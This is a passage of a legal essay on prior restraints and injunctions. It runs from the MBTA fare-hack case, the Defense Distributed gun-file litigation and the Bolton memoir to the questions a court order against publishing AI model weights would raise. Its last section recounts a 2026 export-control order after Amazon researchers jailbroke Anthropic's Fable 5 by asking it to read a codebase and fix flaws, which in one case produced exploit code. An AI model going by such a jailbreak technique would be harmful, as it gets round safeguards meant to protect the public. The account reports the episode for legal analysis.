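Judge Douglas Woodlock, who was on weekend duty, held a hearing on Saturday and signed a TRO at 1:30 p.m. *Temporary Restraining Order* (Woodlock, 2008) gave the agency less than it had asked for. It barred the students from providing any "program, information, software code, or command" that would materially help someone attack the fare system, and the students canceled the talk.

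Woodlock's list closely follows the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act punishes anyone who intentionally damages a protected computer by knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command," and it lets victims sue for an injunction. The MBTA was in effect arguing that teaching an audience to beat the fare system was such a transmission. According to Dark Reading's *Judge Lifts Gag Order On Student Subway Hackers*, its lawyers also argued that the students had defrauded the transit system and that the damage affected a government computer used for national security purposes.

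The students replied that Congress had not meant to cover slides and magnetic cards. The phrase fits a virus sent into a computer much better than a talk given to people. If explaining a flaw counted as transmitting an attack, most lectures on computer security would be legally risky.

The case then passed to Judge George O'Toole. On August 14 he left the TRO in place and told the students to hand over more documents so that he could assess whether they could discuss their research publicly. By then anyone could read the slides and court papers online, as the Harvard JOLT Digest noted at the time. On August 19 O'Toole refused the five-month injunction the MBTA wanted and ended the TRO. He found that the agency was unlikely to win its computer-fraud claim.

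The students won on the meaning of a statute. The journalist Dan Kennedy, quoted in adamg's *Judge lifts gag order against those MIT students* (2008), a post on a Boston news site, called it "not much of a victory for the First Amendment". He had a point, because the conference had ended more than a week before the judge lifted the order, and the MBTA had prevented the talk despite its weak legal theory.

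A company that feared a newly released model would break into its network might try the same theory against the developer. The same objection would apply, because the developer would be sending the weights to people who wanted them, not into the company's computers.

### The printable pistol and the export rules

The later dispute began with the Liberator, a 3D-printable pistol that is all plastic except for its metal firing pin. Cody Wilson, founder of the Texas company Defense Distributed, posted the design files on May 5, 2013. Three days later the State Department told him to take them down, and he did. By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, according to *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020). The article is the fullest account of these events, but it is partisan, since Blackman is one of the company's lawyers.

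No federal law expressly banned posting such files. The State Department relied on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which lets the President control weapons exports. The department's regulations covered "technical data" about any item on the United States Munitions List, and they defined an export to include disclosing such data to a foreigner, even within the United States. Because foreigners can read a public website, the department treated posting a file as exporting it. Exporting without approval could bring up to twenty years in prison. No rule set a deadline for officials to answer a request for approval.

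The export rules were a licensing system. Beginning in 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that they would violate the First Amendment if they worked as a prior restraint on unclassified information that private citizens had produced.

Defense Distributed sued in Austin in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction against the rules. The trial judge refused. He accepted that the files were speech but thought the rules were aimed at exports rather than any message, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal by two votes to one. It declined to decide whether the company was likely to win.

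The majority compared harms instead. It reasoned that national security "might be permanently harmed" if the files went up, while the company's rights "might be temporarily harmed" if they stayed down, as quoted in Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*. (The headline is wrong, because the court did not decide whether the files were speech.) Gurfein used much the same reasoning for his first order against the *New York Times*, and it has the same weakness.

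Which side sought the injunction mattered a great deal, because that side had to justify it. In 1971 it was the government, which wanted to stop the newspapers from publishing. Here it was the company, which wanted to lift regulations that already restrained it. The heavy presumption against prior restraint should have counted in the company's favor in assessing its chance of winning, but the majority skipped that assessment.

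Judge Edith Jones dissented. In her view, the majority had accepted "a rote incantation of national security". She thought the rules singled out speech by topic and should face strict scrutiny. In nearly forty years of export controls, she wrote, the State Department had never acted against anyone for posting files on the internet. She also found the department's position incoherent, because officials conceded that Americans could circulate the same information at conferences and in libraries, where foreigners could get it just as easily.

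The full Fifth Circuit voted nine to five against rehearing the case, and in January 2018 the Supreme Court declined to take it. By then Wilson's files had been off his website for more than four and a half years, and no appeals court had ruled on whether the restraint was lawful.

### A settlement and four emergency motions

The government settled on June 29, 2018. As late as April, it had told the court that printed weapons posed "unique threats" to world peace and national security, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). Under the settlement, the State Department would temporarily take the files off the Munitions List while it wrote a permanent rule, and would send Wilson a letter approving their release by July 27. Blackman cites a report that the Justice Department had advised that the government would probably lose on First Amendment grounds.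 The company announced that it would publish the files on August 1.

Over the next few days opponents filed four requests for a TRO, and Blackman argued against all of them. Three gun control groups filed the first late on Wednesday, July 25, asking to join the Austin case and block the settlement. Blackman argued that the groups could show no injury of their own. Judge Robert Pitman heard the request on Friday afternoon and ruled against them from the bench. Within ninety minutes the government issued the approval letter. That evening, five days earlier than advertised, Wilson uploaded ten files, only one of which was ready for a printer.

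Pennsylvania asked a federal judge for an order on Sunday afternoon, unaware that the files were already online. The judge held a telephone hearing within hours and pointed out that the state had not shown why its claims belonged in federal court. Blackman offered to block visitors from Pennsylvania and to post nothing new for the time being, and the judge denied the request as moot.

New Jersey went to its own state court on Monday, arguing that publication would be negligent and a public nuisance, the legal category Minnesota had once used against Jay Near's newspaper. The judge would not rule ex parte. After a hearing on Tuesday, he refused a worldwide ban and accepted the same kind of offer. But blocking only one state's residents from a website proved hard, because phone companies route mobile traffic across state lines. A phone in Newark could appear to be in Manhattan, so Wilson ended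 up blocking every mobile device.

### *Washington v. State Department*

The fourth request succeeded because the states sought an order against a different party, the State Department. On Monday, July 30, Washington, seven other states and the District of Columbia sued the department in Seattle. They also named the company as a defendant but asked for no order against it. They sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside a federal agency's decision if the agency broke the rules for making it.

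In *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2018), Judge Robert Lasnik granted the temporary restraining order at 4:35 p.m. on Tuesday. He found that the states would probably win on procedure. The Arms Export Control Act requires thirty days' notice to Congress before an item comes off the Munitions List, and the President's delegation of authority required the Secretary of Defense to agree. Lasnik saw no sign that the State Department had met either requirement.

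He then applied the ordinary test for emergency relief. Printed guns that nobody could trace or detect might reach felons and domestic abusers, which he considered a likely and irreparable harm. Against this he weighed only "a delay in lifting regulatory restrictions" that the company had already been under for five years. Shear, Hsu and Johnson reported in *Judge Blocks Attempt to Post Blueprints for 3-D Guns* (2018) that he said from the bench there were "serious First Amendment issues" to work out later, but he did not weigh them in the written order.

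If the states had asked Lasnik to forbid Wilson to publish, they would have faced the heavy presumption against prior restraints and probably Justice Stewart's requirement that publication would "surely" cause harm. Because they challenged the agency's procedure instead, they had to prove only that the agency had probably skipped a step and that harm was likely. The effect on Wilson was almost the same. At the end of the hearing, Blackman asked whether his client had to take down the site. Lasnik said no, since nobody had requested that. Blackman then asked whether the order made his client's actions illegal under federal law. "That's right," Lasnik answered, "which anarchists do all the time." Wilson shut the site down that evening.

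The order can be defended on the grounds that an agency should not escape a duty to notify Congress by settling a lawsuit, and that Lasnik was only restoring an existing rule. But if that rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a judge should not have restored it, whatever procedure the department had neglected. The Fifth Circuit had avoided deciding whether it was, and the government reportedly expected to lose on that question. Lasnik could postpone deciding it only by leaving the restraint in place.

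The judge's finding of urgency was also weak. He wrote that the harm would follow if the files "are posted tomorrow as promised", but ten of them had been online since Friday and people had downloaded them thousands of times. Blackman says he told the judge this. The order could still prevent Wilson from adding new designs, but the Liberator had already been public for five years.

The parties agreed to extend the TRO to August 28, and on August 27 Lasnik replaced it with a preliminary injunction. This time he considered the company's speech rights. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, he assumed that the company had a First Amendment interest but declined to resolve the constitutional question on the evidence he had. He called the burden on the company's rights irreparable but found it "dwarfed by the irreparable harms the states are likely to suffer" (quoted in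 Levenson and Allen, CNN, 2018).

Lasnik based that conclusion partly on the publisher's motive. The Washington State Attorney General's Office quotes his finding that the company wanted "to arm every citizen outside of the government's traditional control mechanisms". He also reasoned that the company could still email or mail the files to Americans, so its right to publish was "currently abridged, but it has not been abrogated". The Washington Free Beacon pointed out that "abridging" is the word the First Amendment uses for what Congress may not do. The availability of other channels can help justify a restriction under intermediate scrutiny, but it doesn't normally justify a prior restraint.

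The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the files were only instructions and that any crime would occur when somebody built an illegal gun. It found the judge's worry about undetectable weapons especially weak, because it depended on the possibility that someone could modify the designs to make such weapons.

### Where the gun-file cases stand

In November 2019 Lasnik ruled for the states and threw out the State Department's temporary change and its letter to Wilson. The department had been working on the permanent rule, which would transfer control of most such files to the Commerce Department. The states sued again, and on March 6, 2020, another Seattle judge, Richard Jones, blocked the rule as it applied to files for printing guns.

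The Ninth Circuit reversed Jones on April 27, 2021. Two of the three judges concluded that courts have no authority to review such changes to the list, as Courthouse News reported. The government had made a similar objection to Lasnik in 2018 without success. The injunction ended on May 26, according to the Federal Register (2021). Apart from short gaps, court rulings had kept the restriction in place for almost three years after the first TRO.

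New Jersey acted more directly in November 2018, when it made it a crime to distribute digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed was already suing the state's attorney general in Texas, and the parties spent much of the next seven years disputing which court should hear the case. A Texas judge transferred it to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit later held that the transfer was wrong and asked for the case back, but the New Jersey judge declined.

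In the Third Circuit's February 2026 ruling for the state, Krause also rejected an argument that the statute was too vague to obey. She reasoned that the statute covers only digital models and instructions that can program a printer to make a gun or its parts, so it does not apply to a text file about firearms law. The court refused a rehearing in April. In its pending petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) raises one question about computer code and another about the transfer, so the Justices could take the case without addressing code.

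Krause records that the company sold the files on USB drives and memory cards by mail in autumn 2018 and returned to online distribution in 2020. It now screens its customers and refuses people abroad, as well as New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms license.

### Gun files and model weights

Weights and gun files pose some of the same problems for a judge. Neither does anything without a machine, the feared harm depends on what strangers choose to do after the release, and people can modify both. A developer whose model refuses dangerous requests until someone retrains it could make the Cato Institute's complaint about designs that somebody might modify. A judge asking only whether harm is likely could answer that such retraining is cheap and easy to foresee. Under Stewart's test, the retraining would be a reason to doubt that the harm is "direct".

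The developer would have a better argument about lawful uses than the publisher of a pistol file. The file is for making a pistol, so banning it deprives the public of little besides that design. Weights that might help someone grow a virus can also be used to translate letters and write software, so an order against them would take away many more uses from many more people. But a design file is easier to describe as communication than weights are, because a person can open it and see the shape of each part.

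The government would have a stronger argument for irreparable harm with an unreleased model, because the developer may still hold every copy. The design Lasnik was trying to contain had been circulating since 2013.

Officials or states could not easily repeat the Seattle strategy, though. It worked because a licensing rule already covered the files and an agency had tried to lift it. If no such rule covers a model, a developer needs no federal approval to post the weights, and a court has no agency decision to suspend. The judge would have to order the developer not to publish, and the developer could cite the Pentagon Papers case in its defense.

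## The Bolton memoir, 2020, and copies already distributed

In June 2020 the government asked a judge to stop publication of a memoir by John Bolton, President Donald Trump's former National Security Advisor. Bolton had signed a promise to keep secrets, which the government didn't have from the newspapers in 1971 or *The Progressive* in 1979. The judge thought Bolton had probably broken his promise, but refused to stop publication because the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies.

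Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and left in September 2019. Judge Royce Lamberth of the federal trial court in Washington describes the agreements Bolton signed in *United States of America v. John R. Bolton* (2020). One barred him from disclosing classified information to unauthorized people without written permission. Another required him to submit for review any writing that might contain the most tightly held intelligence, and to get written approval before showing it to anyone without clearance.

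Bolton submitted his manuscript for prepublication review on December 30, 2019. Ellen Knight, who ran these reviews at the National Security Council, found significant amounts of classified material and spent months working with him on changes. On April 27, 2020, she told him she thought none remained, but she did not send the written approval. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emergency Application for Temporary Restraining Order and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020), Bolton's successor had read the manuscript, disagreed with her, and asked another official to review it again. On June 8, a White House lawyer wrote to Bolton that the book still contained classified information. By then Bolton had sent the final text to his publisher, Simon & Schuster, without telling the government.

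The government filed its emergency motion on Wednesday, June 17, six days before the book's release date. Bolton's lawyers, Cooper and Kirk, replied on Thursday in *Defendant's Combined Memorandum in Support of His Motion to Dismiss* (2020). Lamberth heard the case on Friday and ruled on Saturday. The government had sued only Bolton, but it asked Lamberth to order him to tell his publisher to delay the release, and to retrieve and destroy copies that other people already had.

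### A finding against Bolton and a ruling for him

Lamberth wrote that Bolton had "gambled with the national security of the United States". He was unsympathetic to the complaint that the review took too long, remarking that many Americans can't renew a passport in four months. Bolton could have sued over the delay. Instead he bet that the book contained nothing classified, and Lamberth concluded that he was wrong. The judge based this partly on classified statements and a sealed hearing that only the government attended, so Bolton's lawyers could not answer that evidence.

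But the government also had to show that an injunction would prevent irreparable harm, and Lamberth held that a strong case that Bolton had broken his promise could not make up for weakness on this point. Booksellers across the United States had the book, and thousands of copies had gone to Europe, India and the Middle East. A CBS reporter had held a copy while questioning the White House press secretary. The Authors Guild noted that pirated copies also seemed to be online. Lamberth wrote that Bolton might well have done irreparable harm, but that an order could no longer prevent it.

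The government replied that an order could at least limit further distribution, for example by stopping the audiobook. Lamberth answered that "even a handful of copies in circulation could irrevocably destroy confidentiality", because one person in a coffee shop could put the contents online. He also refused to order the nationwide seizure and destruction of a political memoir.

The ruling let the book come out but did little for freedom of the press. Lamberth wrote that he did not need to address the wider First Amendment concerns, and he did not apply Justice Stewart's 1971 test. If the government had sued before the books left the warehouse, he would probably have granted an order against Bolton. Lamberth issued another opinion in the lawsuit, *United States v. Bolton* (2021), before the Justice Department dropped it in June 2021. Bolton pleaded not guilty in October 2025 in a separate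 criminal case, which Vandergriff summarizes in *United States v. Bolton* (2025).

### Why a signed promise changes the law

Less than ten months after the Pentagon Papers ruling, the government obtained an ex parte temporary restraining order against Victor Marchetti, the former CIA officer whose secrecy agreement was part of Warren's reasoning about *The Progressive*. Marchetti argued that the government had not met the heavy burden that applied to the newspapers. In *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti*, Chief Judge Haynsworth (1972) upheld an injunction anyway because Marchetti had learned the secrets in a position of trust and had promised to keep them.

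The promise did not cancel his First Amendment rights. Haynsworth limited the injunction to classified information that was not already public, and gave the CIA at most thirty days to review anything Marchetti submitted. But within those limits the government had to prove only that the information was classified and still secret, which was far easier than proving, as in 1971, that publication would "surely" cause damage.

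The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, had published a book about the agency's work in Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. The Court still held that Snepp had broken his promise by skipping the review, and it gave all his profits to the government. It addressed his prior restraint argument in a footnote, calling the agreement a reasonable way to protect a vital interest. It added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without a written agreement.

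Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Brennan and Marshall, objected that no statute, contract term or earlier case authorized taking the profits. He also thought the Court should not have decided such a new question without full argument. Taking profits would do little against a weight release in any case, because a developer that gives its weights away has no royalties to surrender.

Employees of AI companies commonly sign secrecy agreements too, but with the company, not with the government. The company can sue an employee who leaks the weights. If the company itself publishes them, nobody has broken the agreement, and the government couldn't enforce it anyway because it isn't a party. An employee with a security clearance has also promised to protect classified information, but that does not ordinarily include weights that a private company trained for its own use.

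A developer that lets the government test its models has a closer relationship with the government. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The announcement describes testing, information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", but mentions no promise to delay a release or wait for approval. If a developer signed such a promise, the government would cite *Marchetti*, and the developer would reply that it had never been a government employee with access to government secrets.

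The government's best precedent for a company is a case Haynsworth cited about the E. W. Bliss Company, which made torpedoes for the government and claimed the right to reveal the design to other customers. The Supreme Court upheld an injunction and agreed that secrecy "might almost be implied" from the nature of the work. That reasoning could apply to a company that builds a model for the military under contract. It fits poorly if a company builds a model with its own money and shows it to government testers, because then the company is sharing its secrets with the government. If the testers told the company something classified about what the model can do, the company would have to keep that secret, but this alone would not make the weights classified.

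### Whom an order binds

The government had a contract with Bolton but not with his publisher, Simon & Schuster. In *United States v. Bolton* (2020), the ACLU of the District of Columbia objects that the proposed order would have bound a publisher that was not a party to the case. The government relied on Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d)(2), which the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* reproduces. Under that rule, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. Each must have actual notice of the order to be bound.

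In *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945), Justice Robert Jackson explained that the rule stops a defendant from getting around an order by having somebody else do the forbidden act. But he also wrote that a court may not punish people "who act independently" and whose rights have not been decided.

The government argued that Simon & Schuster was acting with Bolton, and that booksellers would be too once they heard of the order. The argument about the publisher was plausible, since Bolton had given it the book to sell, but the argument about booksellers was weaker. In *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc.* (1998), Judge Scheindlin of the federal court in New York considered an injunction against the publisher of *The Joy of Trek*, a book about *Star Trek*. The publisher had shipped nearly 6,000 copies months earlier. Scheindlin held that the order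 did not stop shops from selling copies they had already bought, even though they could return unsold ones. If the shops were infringing copyright, Paramount could sue them.

An order against a developer would cover the company and any employee who knew of it, even one who uploaded the weights from a home computer. A hosting platform that knew of the order and then helped the developer publish would also risk contempt.

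The platform's position is less clear if the weights were uploaded before the order was issued. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (Flaum, 2010), a website refused to remove defamatory posts after a court had ordered the people who wrote them to take them down. The Seventh Circuit held that the order did not bind the site because, according to FindLaw's *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), its operators had done nothing relevant since before the injunction. But in *Arista Records, LLC, et al. v. Vita Tkach, et al* (Nathan, 2015), a dispute over copycat music sites, a New York judge found that a TRO did bind Cloudflare, which helps websites deliver their pages. The Antonin Scalia Law School explains that Cloudflare had kept providing services to the banned sites.

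A platform that sends out a large file on request looks more like Cloudflare than like a site that only leaves old posts up. The developer could usually delete its own page, so a judge could order it to do so without deciding whether the order bound the platform. If the developer tried to delete the page and the platform refused, the platform would have a good defense, because the developer would be obeying the order. Scheindlin wrote that someone acting with a defendant can't violate an injunction unless the defendant is violating it too.

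To avoid such arguments, the government might ask the judge to name hosting companies in the order. But in *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1*, another judge declined to decide in advance whether service providers who received notice would be acting with the defendants. Even a successful request can take time. In the Cloudflare case, three weeks passed between the TRO and the ruling that the order applied to Cloudflare.

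An independent mirror is a copy of the files that someone other than the developer puts online. If its operator downloaded the weights before the order and had no arrangement with the developer, the order would not apply to the operator, for much the same reason that the shops could keep selling *The Joy of Trek*. To stop the mirror, the government would have to sue the operator and justify a new restraint. If the developer had asked the operator to set up the mirror to get around the order, both could be in contempt.

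Distribution over a file-sharing network is harder still to stop, because users send pieces of the file directly to one another and there may be no central company to sue. The order would require the developer to stop sharing its own copy, but other users could continue unless they were working with the developer and knew of the order.

The order would not cover a person abroad who acts independently, for the same reason it would not cover an unconnected American. The government would also have trouble suing that person separately. Scheindlin quotes a 1930 ruling that a court has power only over people who have been properly served with legal papers and can have their day in court, and that it "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". The order would in principle cover the developer's overseas employees, but an American judge might have no practical way to punish one who stayed out of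 the country.

### Obeying an order while appealing it

Under the collateral bar rule, a developer must normally obey even an unconstitutional order until a court lifts it. The civil rights leaders in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) marched on Good Friday, two days after a judge issued an injunction, without first asking the Alabama courts to lift it. The judge sentenced each of them to five days in jail and a $50 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested that the case would have been different if they had challenged the order and met with "delay or frustration".

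The Court also made an exception for orders that are "transparently invalid", and a Rhode Island newspaper later relied on it. In 1985 the FBI gave the *Providence Journal* records of its illegal bugging of the late Raymond L. S. Patriarca, a reputed organized crime leader. His son sued under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal wiretapping law and the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. On November 13 a judge issued a TRO against publication, and the newspaper published an article the next day. The judge lifted the order on November 19 because he thought higher courts would probably find it unconstitutional, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newspaper in Contempt; Case Could Go to High Court*. He still convicted the paper and its editor of contempt, fining the paper $100,000 and giving the editor a suspended eighteen-month jail sentence with 200 hours of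 community service.

An appeals panel reversed the convictions. Judge Wisdom (1986) wrote in *In the Matter of Application to Adjudge the Providence Journal Company* that a publisher may challenge a transparently invalid restraint on "pure speech" by violating it. The order in this case had no plausible legal basis, and other news organizations already had the same records. But a publisher must obey an order that had "any pretence to validity" when the judge issued it.

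The full U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit further narrowed a publisher's freedom to disobey a transparently invalid order in *In the Matter of Application to Adjudge the Providence Journal Company* (1987). The publisher must first make a good faith effort to get emergency relief from an appeals court. If the appeals court can't be reached or doesn't rule in time, the publisher may publish and defend itself later. The court acknowledged that this statement was not strictly necessary to its decision. It excused the *Journal* because the requirement was new and the paper had only about eight and a half hours before its deadline.

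In the Indiana University Media School's *Do they defiantly put themselves "above the law"?*, the newspaper's editor recalls that the Supreme Court resolved the case on procedural grounds in 1988. The Court therefore set no national rule. *News Media And the Law* describes an earlier case, *Dickinson*, in which a federal court relied on *Walker* to bar the press from using this defense.

A developer would be unwise to rely on the exception. Whether weights are speech is unsettled, so an order against releasing them would almost certainly have some pretence to validity. The developer also has less reason to hurry than a daily newspaper, since its model will usually still be useful after an appeal. Its safest course is to obey the order and ask the appeals court for an emergency ruling the same day.

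### Whether a late order is still worth having

Before the first upload, the government needs to restrain only one company, which has a lot to lose from defying a judge. In 1979, the government dropped its case after a newspaper not covered by the court's orders printed Charles Hansen's letter. It would face the same problem once model weights were uploaded, but with many more copies, which could be made within hours, depending on connection speeds.

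Lamberth's reasoning only partly fits model weights, though. A classified fact loses most of its protection once a hostile government has read it, so stopping the audiobook would have achieved little. The danger from a model may depend more on how many people can run it. If officials fear misuse by amateurs, removing the official download could deter some who would not know where else to look or which copy to trust. An order might also reduce the risk by stopping the developer from releasing improved versions or helping people run the model, even though the original weights were still available.

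A determined wrongdoer is more likely to search for a copy than someone who wants help with homework. A late order might therefore keep the model from many lawful users while only briefly delaying the people it was meant to stop. News of the lawsuit could also lead others to download and share the weights before they became harder to find.

Judges have disagreed about how much a late order must achieve. Warren kept his injunction against *The Progressive* because nobody had shown that it had become ineffective, and Lasnik blocked the gun files in Seattle although the Liberator had been public for five years. Lamberth instead required the government to show that an order would still prevent harm. His approach is more consistent with the heavy presumption against prior restraints, and with Judge Wisdom's view that anyone seeking one must show it would work. To meet that standard after a release,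 the government would need evidence of how many copies were circulating, who was likely to have them, and how much harder an order would make it for dangerous users to get a copy.

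## The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5, 2026

In June 2026 the US government got two AI models switched off worldwide, without asking a judge, about a day after officials heard of a security problem. The Commerce Department used export control law, which until then had affected AI mostly through limits on selling chips. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented. The order restricted who could use the models, which ran on servers, and did not concern publishing weights. But a developer planning a weight release would want to know whether the department could send it a similar letter.

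### The shutdown

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and nobody had objected.

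On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

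Lutnick's order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Accounts differ on whether a 90-minute deadline came by telephone or with the Commerce Department's directive. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m., more than four hours before the letter, and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The law firm HSF Kramer attaches the deadline to the directive, and TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that a customer's later lawsuit does too. If the Anthropic source is right, the government first made its demand by telephone, before issuing any order, and the company let the deadline pass.

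Refusing to comply with the letter would have been riskier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would have faced financial and civil penalties. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the department also threatened prosecution.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, but he left Fable 5 under the ban. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that he could "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements if circumstances changed. On June 30 he told the company that it no longer needed a license for either model, which ended the standoff after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News'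 *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's public explanation was that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards by wording their requests in particular ways, a technique known as jailbreaking, but they disagree about whether this gave anyone a dangerous ability.

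David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused because it cared more about keeping its consumer product on sale, and the export order was a reluctant last resort.

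Anthropic answered on June 12 that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on June 30, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which helps the government's case a little. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and two models from OpenAI. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research.

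Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the flaw down, but it named the models it had tested so that other researchers could try to repeat the comparison. Officials, by contrast, described the danger in general terms. One official also gave Axios a different reason for the order, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. That would be a reason to delay any model with such hacking skills, whether or not somebody had jailbroken it.

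The two sides resolved the dispute with a technical fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Nobody had to testify about which account of the flaw was right. A judge might have ruled against the government for vagueness, as Judge Gesell did in the Pentagon Papers case.

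### How a letter did the work of an injunction

The Commerce Department normally restricts an export by publishing a rule, often after inviting public comment. A quicker method is an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction and takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department keeps these letters private and has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The breadth of the order to Anthropic was new, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

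Lutnick cited two authorities, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither is an obvious basis for denying a Canadian programmer access to a model.

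The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the department did not yet have that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible government reply that access might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the export rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

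These doubts did not delay the order, because Lutnick did not have to file a complaint, submit evidence or convince anyone that the harm would be irreparable. Anthropic had to comply first and could apply for a license or sue later. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, but it did not sue over the export letter. HSF Kramer suggests that companies may get faster and better results by cooperating than by suing. If most companies take that advice, courts will have few chances to decide whether such letters are lawful.

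### Access to a model and publication of a file

The order worked because the models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners could cut off. For the same reason it was reversible, and customers had Fable 5 back within three weeks. Once a developer has published weights, the government has no equivalent way to cut off or restore access.

Before publication, the government's legal theory would be simpler for weights than it was for Fable 5. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A developer that sends a weights file abroad has plainly transferred that technology, so the department would not need a new theory about remote access. In January 2025 the Biden administration put some model weights on the export control list. That May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it does not enforce.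 Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the licensing requirement had not applied to open-weight models anyway, because nobody can practically contain them after publication.

The export rules also exclude published material more generally. The Harvard Law Review describes section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations as an exception for widely disseminated software, and connects it to the First Amendment value of free access to information. Once a model's weights were released, the exception would probably cover them, so the department could not require a license each time someone sent a copy abroad. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, compares the result to guarding a factory while the blueprints are online. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*,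 thinks controls can still help at that stage, but only "at the right chokepoints".

The exclusion protects the developer less certainly during the three days before the imagined Thursday release, because the weights are not yet public. The department could declare by letter on Tuesday that posting them where foreigners can download them is an export that requires a license. The developer would answer that an exclusion for published material means little if officials can forbid publication. The Fable 5 episode did not settle this, because nobody was trying to publish anything. A company that trusted the exclusion and posted the weights anyway would risk heavy penalties on an untested reading of the rules.

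The State Department relied on the same theory, under a separate set of export rules, when it demanded that Cody Wilson take down his gun files. He complied, although the Justice Department had long doubted that such rules were constitutional. A legally doubtful letter can therefore still secure compliance, at least from a company that prefers not to challenge it.

### Whether the order was a prior restraint

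Lutnick's letter had the outward form of a prior restraint because an official forbade something in advance, backed the ban with penalties, and offered permission only on application. Fable 5 had already been available for three days, but that makes little difference, since Jay Near's newspaper had also been on sale before a judge closed it.

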